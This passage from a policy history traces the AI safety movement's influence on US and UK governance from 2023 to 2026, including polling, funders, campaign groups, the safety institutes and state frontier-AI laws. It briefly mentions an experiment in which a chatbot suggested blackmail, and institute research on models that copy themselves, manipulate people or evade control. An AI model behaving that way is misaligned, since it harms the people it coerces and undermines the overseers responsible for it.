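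Other wealthy people had used similar methods. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, indirectly paid staff in Biden's science office, and Venkatasubramanian thought that Open Philanthropy was copying Schmidt. Technology companies also had much more to spend. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). But unlike lobbyists, who have to ask for meetings, fellows already work in the office and may help write bills.

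Critics and defenders agreed that offices accepted the fellows because Congress had too few staff who understood the technology. Less than 1% of people with new AI doctorates go into government, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable review by Founders Pledge, which advises donors. Zwetsloot hoped that permanent experts would one day make fellowships unnecessary, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower officials. Offices could also take fellows from TechCongress or the American Association for the Advancement of Science, so some of the same senators would probably have had a technical adviser without Horizon, though perhaps one less interested in catastrophic risks.

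In 2024 Cruz opened a Republican investigation into the dispute, asking four agencies whether they had used outside-funded staff to carry out Biden's order. He noted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* that they had finished a great deal of work with only 150 new AI employees. In his letter to RAND, he wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, and treated AI safety standards as a plan to censor Americans. Buchanan later told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethical rule, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Cruz had also complained that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI, which was Horizon's main argument for sending fellows there.

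Late that year he extended the campaign to the network's British side. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups had lobbied on AI without registering as foreign agents, and singled out GovAI. Habryka had feared this kind of backlash. The GovAI activities Cruz listed included co-hosting a conference and submitting comments to the government, both ordinary work for a policy institute.

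## Public support and allies missing in 2023

Congress passed no licensing law for advanced AI, although many American voters were uneasy about the technology. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults, 61% thought AI threatened humanity's future, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future*.

A poll like that measures worry, but not priority (how high voters rank an issue against others such as prices or health care) or organised support (groups with enough members, money or votes to reward or punish a politician). In 2023 people in both countries were fairly worried about AI but gave it almost no priority, and the groups with that kind of political power mostly cared about dangers other than extinction.

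### Worry

YouGov asked about extinction more directly in April 2023, when it surveyed 20,810 American adults. It found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". An earlier question in the survey had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have alarmed people. So YouGov ran a second survey of 1,000 adult citizens, which moved that question later and also asked about eight other threats. Again 46% were concerned about AI, but it ranked fifth of the nine threats. Nuclear weapons concerned 66% of respondents, and an alien invasion concerned 25%.

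The answers about aliens suggest that some people will say they are concerned about almost any disaster a pollster describes. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group in the network, thought "concerned" could mean several things, and asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried about AI day to day. About 72% worried little or not at all. Only 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Even so, 51% supported a pause on some AI research, and 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Rethink Priorities concluded that Americans would probably welcome well-designed regulation but that more extreme positions might have little mass appeal.

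Public opinion on AI was not very firm. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Monmouth University had put the figure at 9% a few months earlier. Monmouth offered fewer answers and described AI as computers that could think for themselves, which may have made people picture something more frightening.

The warnings of 2023 did not make Americans more afraid of extinction. YouGov repeated its question to 1,989 adults on 20 November, after the extinction-risk statement and the Bletchley summit, and 43% were very or somewhat concerned (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023).

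Fear of AI did rise in Britain, but from a very low level. Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. According to its *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), the share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% by about the time of the extinction-risk statement. Nuclear war was still far ahead at 55%.

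Most Britons associated AI with more ordinary problems. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published in the week of the summit, reported that 18% thought first of humanity's survival when somebody mentioned AI, while 50% thought of effects on everyday life, such as jobs. These figures had hardly changed since May. In a survey from July to October, the ONS, Britain's official statistics agency, found that 72% of adults listed the use of personal data without consent among AI's harms, and 68% listed the difficulty of spotting fake news. These worries were much closer to those of trade unions and digital rights groups than to the network's.

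### Priority

Gallup regularly asks Americans an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" From June to December 2023, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer about computers or technology, according to Gallup's *December Wave 1* (2023), which surveyed 1,013 adults in December. Gallup recorded no such answers in October or November, around the time of Biden's executive order and Sunak's summit.

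The British results were similar. Between 4 and 11 October, Ipsos asked 1,017 adults, "What would you say is the most important issue facing Britain today?" and then asked what other issues were important. More people mentioned the economy (38%) than any other issue. Ipsos' *Issues Index* (2023) has no separate line for AI, although it has one each for animal welfare and the Royal Family, which were each mentioned by fewer than 0.5%. Some people may have named AI and been counted among the 11% who gave "other" answers.

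Pollsters didn't treat AI as an election issue either. The Economist/YouGov (2023) asked 1,500 American citizens in early November how important 15 issues were to them, and AI was not one of the 15.

However, an issue can matter in politics without being most people's priority. In Gallup's December survey, only 2% of Americans named guns as the country's most important problem, and 2% each named the environment and abortion. Members of Congress still have to think about all three, because each has voters who care intensely and organisations that tell those voters how their representatives behaved. AI safety advocates likewise needed only a committed minority and somebody to organise it.

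### Campaign groups and their funders

At the start of 2023, no mass-membership organisation was campaigning against catastrophic AI risk. The Future of Life Institute could collect signatures from famous people, as it did for the pause letter in March, but it had no local branches whose members could visit legislators.

PauseAI dates its founding to May 2023, when Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to start it in Utrecht, in the Netherlands. Its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and in November its supporters protested outside the Bletchley summit. Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, a British group, later in 2023. Both groups began after Sunak's government had funded the Taskforce, so neither can have had much influence on that decision.

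The protest groups also had little money by the network's standards. PauseAI US, a separate organisation from the original PauseAI, planned to spend $260,000 a year on salaries, about $24,000 on running costs and up to $15,000 on events. In February 2025 a grant to GovAI was worth $2,995,207, about ten times as much, and one to Oxford's AI Governance Initiative was worth $5,423,018, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. The comparison is rough because a grant can last for several years. The gap was probably wider in 2023, since the Center for AI Safety alone had received two large general grants before PauseAI existed.

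PauseAI US's supporters included the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. Open Philanthropy did not fund the group, and people disagree about why. Someone who raised money for PauseAI US thought Open Philanthropy had put the group off because it wanted Anthropic to win the race to build advanced AI. Others suspected that concern for Dustin Moskovitz's reputation limited what Open Philanthropy could fund and what it could say about its reasons.

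Open Philanthropy's explanation was more ordinary. Luke Muehlhauser, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog, wrote that the organisation turned down most proposals for many different reasons, and that nobody could tell which from the refusal alone. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for some kinds of new policy group, but that years of searching had produced only a few that he and his colleagues expected to have enough effect.

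The accusation about Anthropic is hard to test. Moskovitz's stake in the company gave his philanthropy a conflict of interest. But Tallinn had also invested in Anthropic, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund still gave PauseAI US an initial grant. This shows that money from an Anthropic investor could reach a group that wanted to stop Anthropic's work. It doesn't reveal Tallinn's own opinion, because he leaves those grant decisions to other people on account of his investments.

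Muehlhauser's explanation also has a weakness. He was writing about policy groups, and a funder may find a policy paper easier to judge than a protest. A defender of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that lost its funding, complained that the main donors had no formal criteria for judging proposals. Without published criteria, an applicant cannot tell whether a funder doubts the group's competence or dislikes public campaigning.

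### The letter before Bletchley

Unions and rights groups already had the members that PauseAI lacked. On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to Sunak calling his summit a "missed opportunity". Connected by Data organised the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group, and announced it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023).

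The TUC alone represented 5.5 million people in 48 unions. Other signatories included the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, along with Amnesty International, Liberty, Consumers International and Mozilla. They complained that the summit was closed and that it focused on "remote" existential risks from systems whose makers now wanted to write the rules. They gave examples of people AI was already harming, such as workers fired "by algorithm" and borrowers whose postcode counted against them.

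The UK government (2023) had explained in its introduction to the summit that it would invite a small number of countries, companies and experts who had "already done thinking in this area". Matt Clifford said the organisers would invite about 100 people because Bletchley Park was small and they wanted a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). Both reasons were sensible for a meeting about frontier AI, but favouring people who had already thought about the subject also favoured the network, whose members had focused on it for years.

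The official guest list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), contains 46 academic and civil society bodies.

| Kind of group | On the guest list |
|---|---|
| The network | Open Philanthropy, Center for AI Safety, GovAI, Future of Life Institute, Alignment Research Center, Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Researchers and campaigners on present harms and digital rights | AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla Foundation, Center for Democracy and Technology |
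| Trade unions | None |
| Consumer groups | None |
| Artists' and writers' organisations | None |
| Churches and other faith groups | None |

The government invited researchers on present harms, even the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, which signed the letter. It left out the organisations with large memberships. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 places for technology companies and their trade associations, half of them for American firms. ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, called the guest list "far from inclusive".

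Sunak's officials chose the guests, so the network was not responsible for the TUC's absence. But it had not built a relationship with the TUC that might have made leaving it out awkward. The network's Oxford institutes and San Francisco non-profits also had few ties to some of the Americans most afraid of AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, about 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 saw AI as a threat to humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters, and evangelical Christians were more worried than other people.

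Organised support has limits, and a group's members and money help most when the governing party needs them. The letter's signatories represented tens of millions of workers, but no union got a place at the summit. The Conservative prime minister did not depend on the TUC's members for votes, whereas Biden's party relied on unions and civil rights groups, and his executive order had whole sections on work and discrimination.

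### Why the groups distrusted each other

Rights groups and unions had spent years collecting examples of AI treating people unfairly. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to "error and bias on a massive scale". These groups found it galling to watch ministers create a unit to look for abilities that models might not have yet. Before the summit, Amnesty International (2023) urged the government not to be led by "speculative discourses" about existential threats.

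They also disliked the network's ties to AI executives. The heads of three companies had signed the extinction-risk statement and then received invitations to help governments respond to it. To a union official, these employers seemed to be choosing which of their own faults to discuss.

People in the network worried instead that AI might kill everyone, and critics who called this speculative had not shown that it was wrong. Most measures against present harms would not make extinction less likely. A rule against unfair lending, for example, does not stop a model from deceiving its operators. Hollywood's writers and actors, who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, won limits on its use in their contracts, but those limits did not stop AI companies from training more dangerous systems.

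The network also had a political reason to keep its distance from unions. Rethink Priorities had found in April that Republicans and Democrats did not differ much in their support for a pause. Advocates who wanted to keep the issue nonpartisan might reasonably have worried about appearing beside the AFL-CIO, and Britain's Conservative government might have been less receptive to a cause associated with the TUC.

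That doesn't explain why the network avoided allies who could have put direct pressure on companies. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic proposed supporting artists' copyright lawsuits, workers' complaints and opposition to polluting data centres, since each could slow AI development. The critic thought funders were afraid of offending company leaders, and compared the funders unfavourably with animal welfare groups. Those groups publicise a company's failings, draft binding commitments for it to sign, and increase public pressure while they negotiate.

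The two sides were closer than they sounded. The letter to Sunak argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". But someone needed to get them talking before the summit had them competing for the same seats.

### Whether earlier campaigning would have worked

The network's best excuse is that the public would not have listened before ChatGPT. YouGov's British surveys partly support this. Fear of extinction from AI barely changed between 2016 and early 2022, then more than doubled in about 15 months. A campaigner in 2018 would have had to describe systems that nobody could try, and the public was much more afraid of nuclear war.

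But in the same surveys, the share of Britons who wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022, before ChatGPT and without a mass campaign. It reached 64% in 2023. The pandemic may have made people keener on contingency plans in general, and in 2023 almost as many (62%) wanted a plan for meteorites. This support is shallow, but it suggests that a modest request for preparation could have appealed to the public when a warning of extinction could not.

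An early campaign could also have been useful without persuading most people. Organisations take years to recruit members, train spokespeople and earn the trust of allies. A small group founded in 2018 might have won no policies by the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but it could still have had branches and union contacts by then. By contrast, PauseAI was six months old when its supporters gathered outside Bletchley.

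Others feared that campaigning would do harm by making the subject look ridiculous, turning it into a party issue or attracting extremists. The first fear was reasonable, since the White House press secretary still laughed at a question about extinction in spring 2023. The risk of extremism became clearer in April 2026, when a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reported that the suspect had been active on PauseAI's Discord server. PauseAI and Stop AI, a group known for direct action against OpenAI, condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed inflammatory language from "doomers".

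One alleged attacker is poor evidence of what public campaigns usually do. A group with members and rules may be better able to spot and discourage a violent supporter than a loose collection of websites. But the episode shows how easily opponents can use one person's crime against everyone who shares the fear, and the network's strategists were right to count that as a disadvantage of public campaigning.

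The excuse is therefore fairly good for not running a large campaign about extinction before November 2022. It is much weaker for not building friendly relations with unions, churches and rights groups, because that would have needed only a few people and no change in public opinion.

### New campaigns and alliances

By 2026 some people in the network had decided that public support was worth seeking. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described an event in Berkeley that April, where about a dozen online creators finished an eight-week fellowship. The organisers required 60% of the creators' output to cover AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects by creators since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month, about four times PauseAI US's whole budget.

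ControlAI paid established creators to talk about AI risk because few people watched its own channel. Its videos from 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, a popular science programme run by the YouTube star Hank Green, though Green told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone.

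Video creators are tempted to exaggerate the danger of AI to reach large audiences. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success with one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail. After he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, citing a detail in Anthropic's paper, the video reached 10 million views. Some of the network's advisers in Washington had the opposite incentive in 2023, and made the danger sound milder than they believed it was.

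ControlAI's work with politicians looks more like the old strategy, but its aims are public. By July 2026, more than 125 British lawmakers supported its campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a threat to national and global security. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that Luciana Berger, a Labour member of the House of Lords, was leading the campaign and that ControlAI was also active in Germany, Canada and the United States. As with the parliamentary group for future generations, adding a name requires little commitment from a politician. Berger also wanted serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, which some people who fear an AI race would not welcome.

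British campaigners have sometimes found politicians easier to recruit than volunteers. PauseAI UK drew about 60 volunteers from around the world to its first conference in London in June 2025. Two months later, more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter to Demis Hassabis criticising DeepMind.

The broadest American alliance formed around a declaration on AI policy. Its supporters included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader; and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed. The Future of Life Institute promoted the declaration, whose headings included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". Many signatories did not share the fear of extinction but supported the same measures for other reasons, much as *Bridging the Gap*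 had recommended in 2021.

Some disagreements remain. Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group concerned with fairness and accountability, said funding for the rival camps had polarised the field. She argued that policymakers now saw AI safety as something to support or oppose, when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thought many safety advocates were still "too cozy with AI companies".

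The American public was uneasy about AI by autumn 2026. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the rest were split almost evenly between favoring the Democrats, favoring the Republicans and having no clear preference.

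Jobs remained an easier subject for most people than existential risk. King's College London surveyed more than 4,500 people in Britain and found more fear than excitement about AI, with most respondents expecting it to destroy more jobs than it created (Desmarais, 2026, *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*). The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, said he could imagine self-driving trucks running on his motorway day and night (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

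AI was still very few people's main concern in August and September 2026, when 1% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. Data centres had nevertheless become prominent in major midterm races because they gave voters something local to oppose. A candidate who promises to stop one will please those voters without taking a position on how governments should test AI models.

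## What survived when governments changed

Rishi Sunak lost power in July 2024, and Joe Biden's term ended in January 2025. If the gains of 2023 had depended on a few sympathetic leaders, they should have faded once those leaders were gone. Britain had a second test in July 2026, when Andy Burnham took over as Labour prime minister.

| Gain of 2023 | Its state in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Revoked |
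| US AI Safety Institute | Open under a third name, with no permanent head, and no longer publishing its results |
| AISI | Open under a second name, much larger, and closer to the prime minister |
| Bletchley summit | Followed by summits on broader subjects, though its scientific report survived |

### Biden's order and the American institute

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, fulfilling a promise in the Republicans' 2024 platform. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025) cancelled it along with 77 other orders and memoranda. Its opening passage attacked diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, but did not mention AI.

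The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lasted longer. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) told CAISI staff to keep testing models under voluntary agreements, but to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control, the network's most distinctive worry, was not among the examples. They were also to compare American and foreign systems and help resist foreign rules that would burden American companies.

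Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the institute's core mission had continued thanks to bipartisan support. Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition.

MacKenzie was right that the testing would go on, but the institute lost much of its independence in 2026. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed the institute's new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, where he had worked. In June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its test reports. Burns's successor resigned after a few months.

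At the end of September Trump ordered officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, and the institute became CAISSI. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. By November the staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics feared the White House would alter or play down findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the institute more money and attention.

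The US institute needed more money. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer also counts half of a two-year federal loan, which brings the budget to about $15 million and makes AISI's almost six times as large. The gap already existed under Biden. Trump's budget request for 2027 would raise the institute's budget to $27 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that it would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration had asked of it.

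### More power, but not for the testers

While the institute was losing influence, the American government was becoming more involved in model releases. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are dangerous enough for the government to ask for early access. NIST has only a consulting role. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

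Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 report for legislators, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. But the report describes a shift from AI safety, which includes aligning systems with human values, to AI security, which focuses on threats such as cyberattacks.

That same month Trump put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which barred the company from offering them to foreign users. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans. The controls lasted three weeks. Coleman and Lawrence argue in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that the result is a "de facto licensing regime", because companies now need the US government's consent to offer their most capable models abroad.

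Jeff Alstott's 2023 proposals would also have let the government hold back a dangerous model, but only after independent experts had assessed it. The American government later stopped a release, as the network had wanted governments to be able to do, but without that expert process. In June 2026 the institute appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision, which came out of arguments among the president's advisers and several business leaders. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

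The institute still had defenders in Trump's party. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it publish again, citing its tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish the institute in law, so that a president could not close it alone. An earlier draft of a broader AI bill would have authorised $100 million for it, but House rules capped the committee's bill at $20 million.

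### AISI moves closer to the prime minister

In February 2025 the Labour government changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, argues that the institute now studies only security risks, as its American counterpart does. Rachovitsa notes that it had removed phrases such as "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability" from its public material, and that a former technology secretary had questioned whether its staff should study bias or freedom of expression.

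The AI Security Institute still lists research on whether models behave as intended, and on whether they could copy themselves, manipulate people or evade control. The network brought these subjects to the Taskforce in 2023. The institute also studies AI's influence on people's views. It cut back its work on fairness and discrimination, where civil rights groups and others concerned about AI's present harms had most wanted action. Ministers therefore kept more of the network's agenda than of its rivals', although they had chosen the word "security" to sound less like the network.

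Burnham abolished DSIT, the science department, and moved responsibility for AISI to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* mentions this in one sentence, and the rest is about a new AI Taskforce (a different body from the one of 2023) meant to improve public services and create growth. Markson (2026), in *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*, reports that Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, answers directly to Burnham. AISI is now closer to the prime minister, but as a small part of a programme to increase the use of AI.

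The institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, up from 23 researchers in February 2024. Several people from 2023 still hold senior posts. Henry de Zoete, who arranged for Downing Street to hear the companies' warnings, is now the institute's director. Ian Hogarth is its chair, and Jade Leung is its vice-chair and a security adviser to Burnham's taskforce. Ollie Ilott, who ran the original Taskforce, heads the staff of Burnham's.

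This makes the British result harder to interpret. AISI outlasted Sunak, which counts against the prediction that it would fade without him, but his successors kept taking advice from some of the same people, including Leung, who was the prime minister's AI adviser from August 2025. Only a prime minister with none of these people as advisers would test whether AISI can manage without allies in Downing Street. Of the four, only Leung belonged to the network before ChatGPT, so AISI's continuity depended more on officials and investors who joined the cause in 2023 than on the earlier network.

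### The law that Labour promised

Labour's promised binding rules have done worse than AISI, since Parliament has still not passed them. In December 2026 the government said it would seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, and it hoped to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to secure that agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had earlier described the government as unable to agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

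A narrower power might still become law. In October ministers proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. The clause would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

The business secretary rejected compulsory testing in December, but that can still be consistent with this clause if ministers want a power they can use when they choose, without imposing a duty on every developer. Such a power would give AISI some protection against a company that refused to cooperate, but not against the American government.

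### The summits after Bletchley

Sunak's summit became a series. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. By the third, in Paris in February 2025, the word "safety" had gone from the title. It was called the AI Action Summit, and the American vice president, JD Vance, said there that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. India hosted an AI Impact Summit a year later.

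Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Rachovitsa dates Britain's turn away from safety, to follow Washington, to this refusal. The British government said the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. If that was the reason, France, as host, had dropped more of the Bletchley agenda than Britain had. Both explanations could be true, since a government that wanted to please Trump would also have looked for a reason it could defend in public.

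The less visible products of Bletchley have lasted better. Yoshua Bengio chaired the scientific report that the summit commissioned, with about 100 experts and a panel of advisers from 30 countries. Several governments founded their own institutes, and in 2024 they formed an international network to run tests together. Britain and the United States later suggested removing "safety" from its name, but the other members refused. Asked about the pressure, the head of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The Americans skipped the second and third joint tests, while Britain's AISI helped to lead both.

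Most of the scientists and officials stayed involved after the heads of government moved on. This is only a partial success for the people who planned Bletchley, because a scientific report cannot commit a country to anything.

### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, supporters of AI safety rules had more success with state legislatures than with Congress. Their first big attempt was California's SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm helped sponsor. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, and two other states followed.

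| Bill | Outcome | What developers of the largest models must do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over serious harm. |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. |
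| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. |
| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect in January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, have an independent audit every year. |

SB 53 asked for less than SB 1047, which is a more obvious explanation for its success than wider alliances. SB 1047 also had the backing of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk, and *Have we already lost?*, a series of LessWrong posts from April 2026, recalls that the public broadly supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After vetoing it, Newsom appointed a group of academics who recommended transparency as a first step, and SB 53 followed their advice. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The law required companies to publish safety frameworks, which they had already promised to do at Seoul.

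The Illinois law complicates this explanation because it brought back the outside audits that Newsom had vetoed. Illinois was the first state to require these audits every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Supporters may have needed a modest law first to show that such rules would not drive companies away.

Alliances mattered more when the states had to defend these laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use Trump's budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Republican governors, state attorneys general from both parties and child-safety groups objected. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (Taft, *Executive Order 14148*). Few of these opponents were worried about extinction; they wanted to protect children, musicians or states' rights, but their effort also helped the safety laws.

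Trump then signed an order against state AI rules, and the two camps that had competed for seats at Bletchley now had a common opponent. The justice department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to Pillsbury. A draft bill from members of both parties would have temporarily overridden some state laws. Transformer reports that most Democrats found this part too broad, which all but ended the bill's chances in that Congress.

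### Industry money in elections

AI investors and executives were also spending on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new campaign group with more than $100 million behind it. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

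Election spending did not prevent the state laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after Leading the Future attacked Bores, and Illinois acted the following July. But before signing, New York's governor negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law. Companies also lobbied her directly, so it is hard to know whether the threat of election spending had any separate effect. Such groups may have the most influence over politicians who see what happened to Bores and decide not to propose a bill, but those decisions leave no record.

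Anthropic's donation also shows how much the network's position had changed since 2023, when nobody on its side had comparable money for elections. The money in 2026 came from an AI company with its own commercial reasons to prefer some rules to others.

Congress may soon have another chance to act on AI safety. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that one technology coalition hopes consumer protection will get more attention when Democrats take the majority in January.

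### Why some gains lasted

Most of the survivals came before the alarming models of 2026, so those models can't explain them. AISI had outlasted Sunak by almost two years when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The American institute had lasted through Trump's first year, and the White House had prepared its request for a larger budget before Mythos appeared. The new models do explain why Trump's administration became more active. An article on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, named models that can find and exploit software flaws as the catalyst for the June order.

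Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) argue in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that AISI's expertise gives Britain early access to foreign models and a say in international discussions, and that an industry of more than 12,500 people has grown up around it. Cavanaugh was a fellow at GovAI, part of the network, so he had some reason to admire the institute. But the companies' own documents independently support the claim that AISI is useful. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found, and none found by its American counterpart.

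Usefulness cannot fully explain AISI's political support, because the American institute had excellent researchers too. Paul Christiano, one of the network's best-known members, was its head of AI safety in July 2026. His colleagues could test models well, but officials were free to ignore the results. AISI's record is also partly a result of its political support, because an institute with six or eight times the money has more chances to prove itself useful. The American institute survived on $10 million a year, which suggests that a large budget affects what a testing body can do more than whether it stays open.

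Ties to national security helped AISI more clearly. In 2025 the government made Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at GCHQ, its interim director, and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that this would strengthen its work with the intelligence agencies. Even a minister who thought "AI safety" meant policing speech could want to know whether a chatbot would help someone attack a power station. In Washington, however, the same concern led the government to give the NSA the most important decisions. Both governments had a national security reason to keep testing models, but this protected the testing institute only in Britain, where the intelligence agencies worked with it.

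Public opinion did little to protect either institute. Voters in both countries were uneasy about AI, but no minister faced a campaign to save AISI, and Trump suffered no obvious political harm for silencing its American counterpart. Public opinion mattered more in US states, where legislators could act on it without waiting for Congress.

Party politics may explain more than any of these. A Conservative prime minister created AISI, and Labour came to power promising to go further, so neither main party had a reason to close it. In America the work began with a Democratic president's executive order that also dealt with discrimination and unions, and Senator Ted Cruz spent 2024 presenting it as censorship. The network had tried to keep AI safety nonpartisan and could not control which president signed the order, but it had focused much of its effort on a White House that might change hands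 within a year or so.

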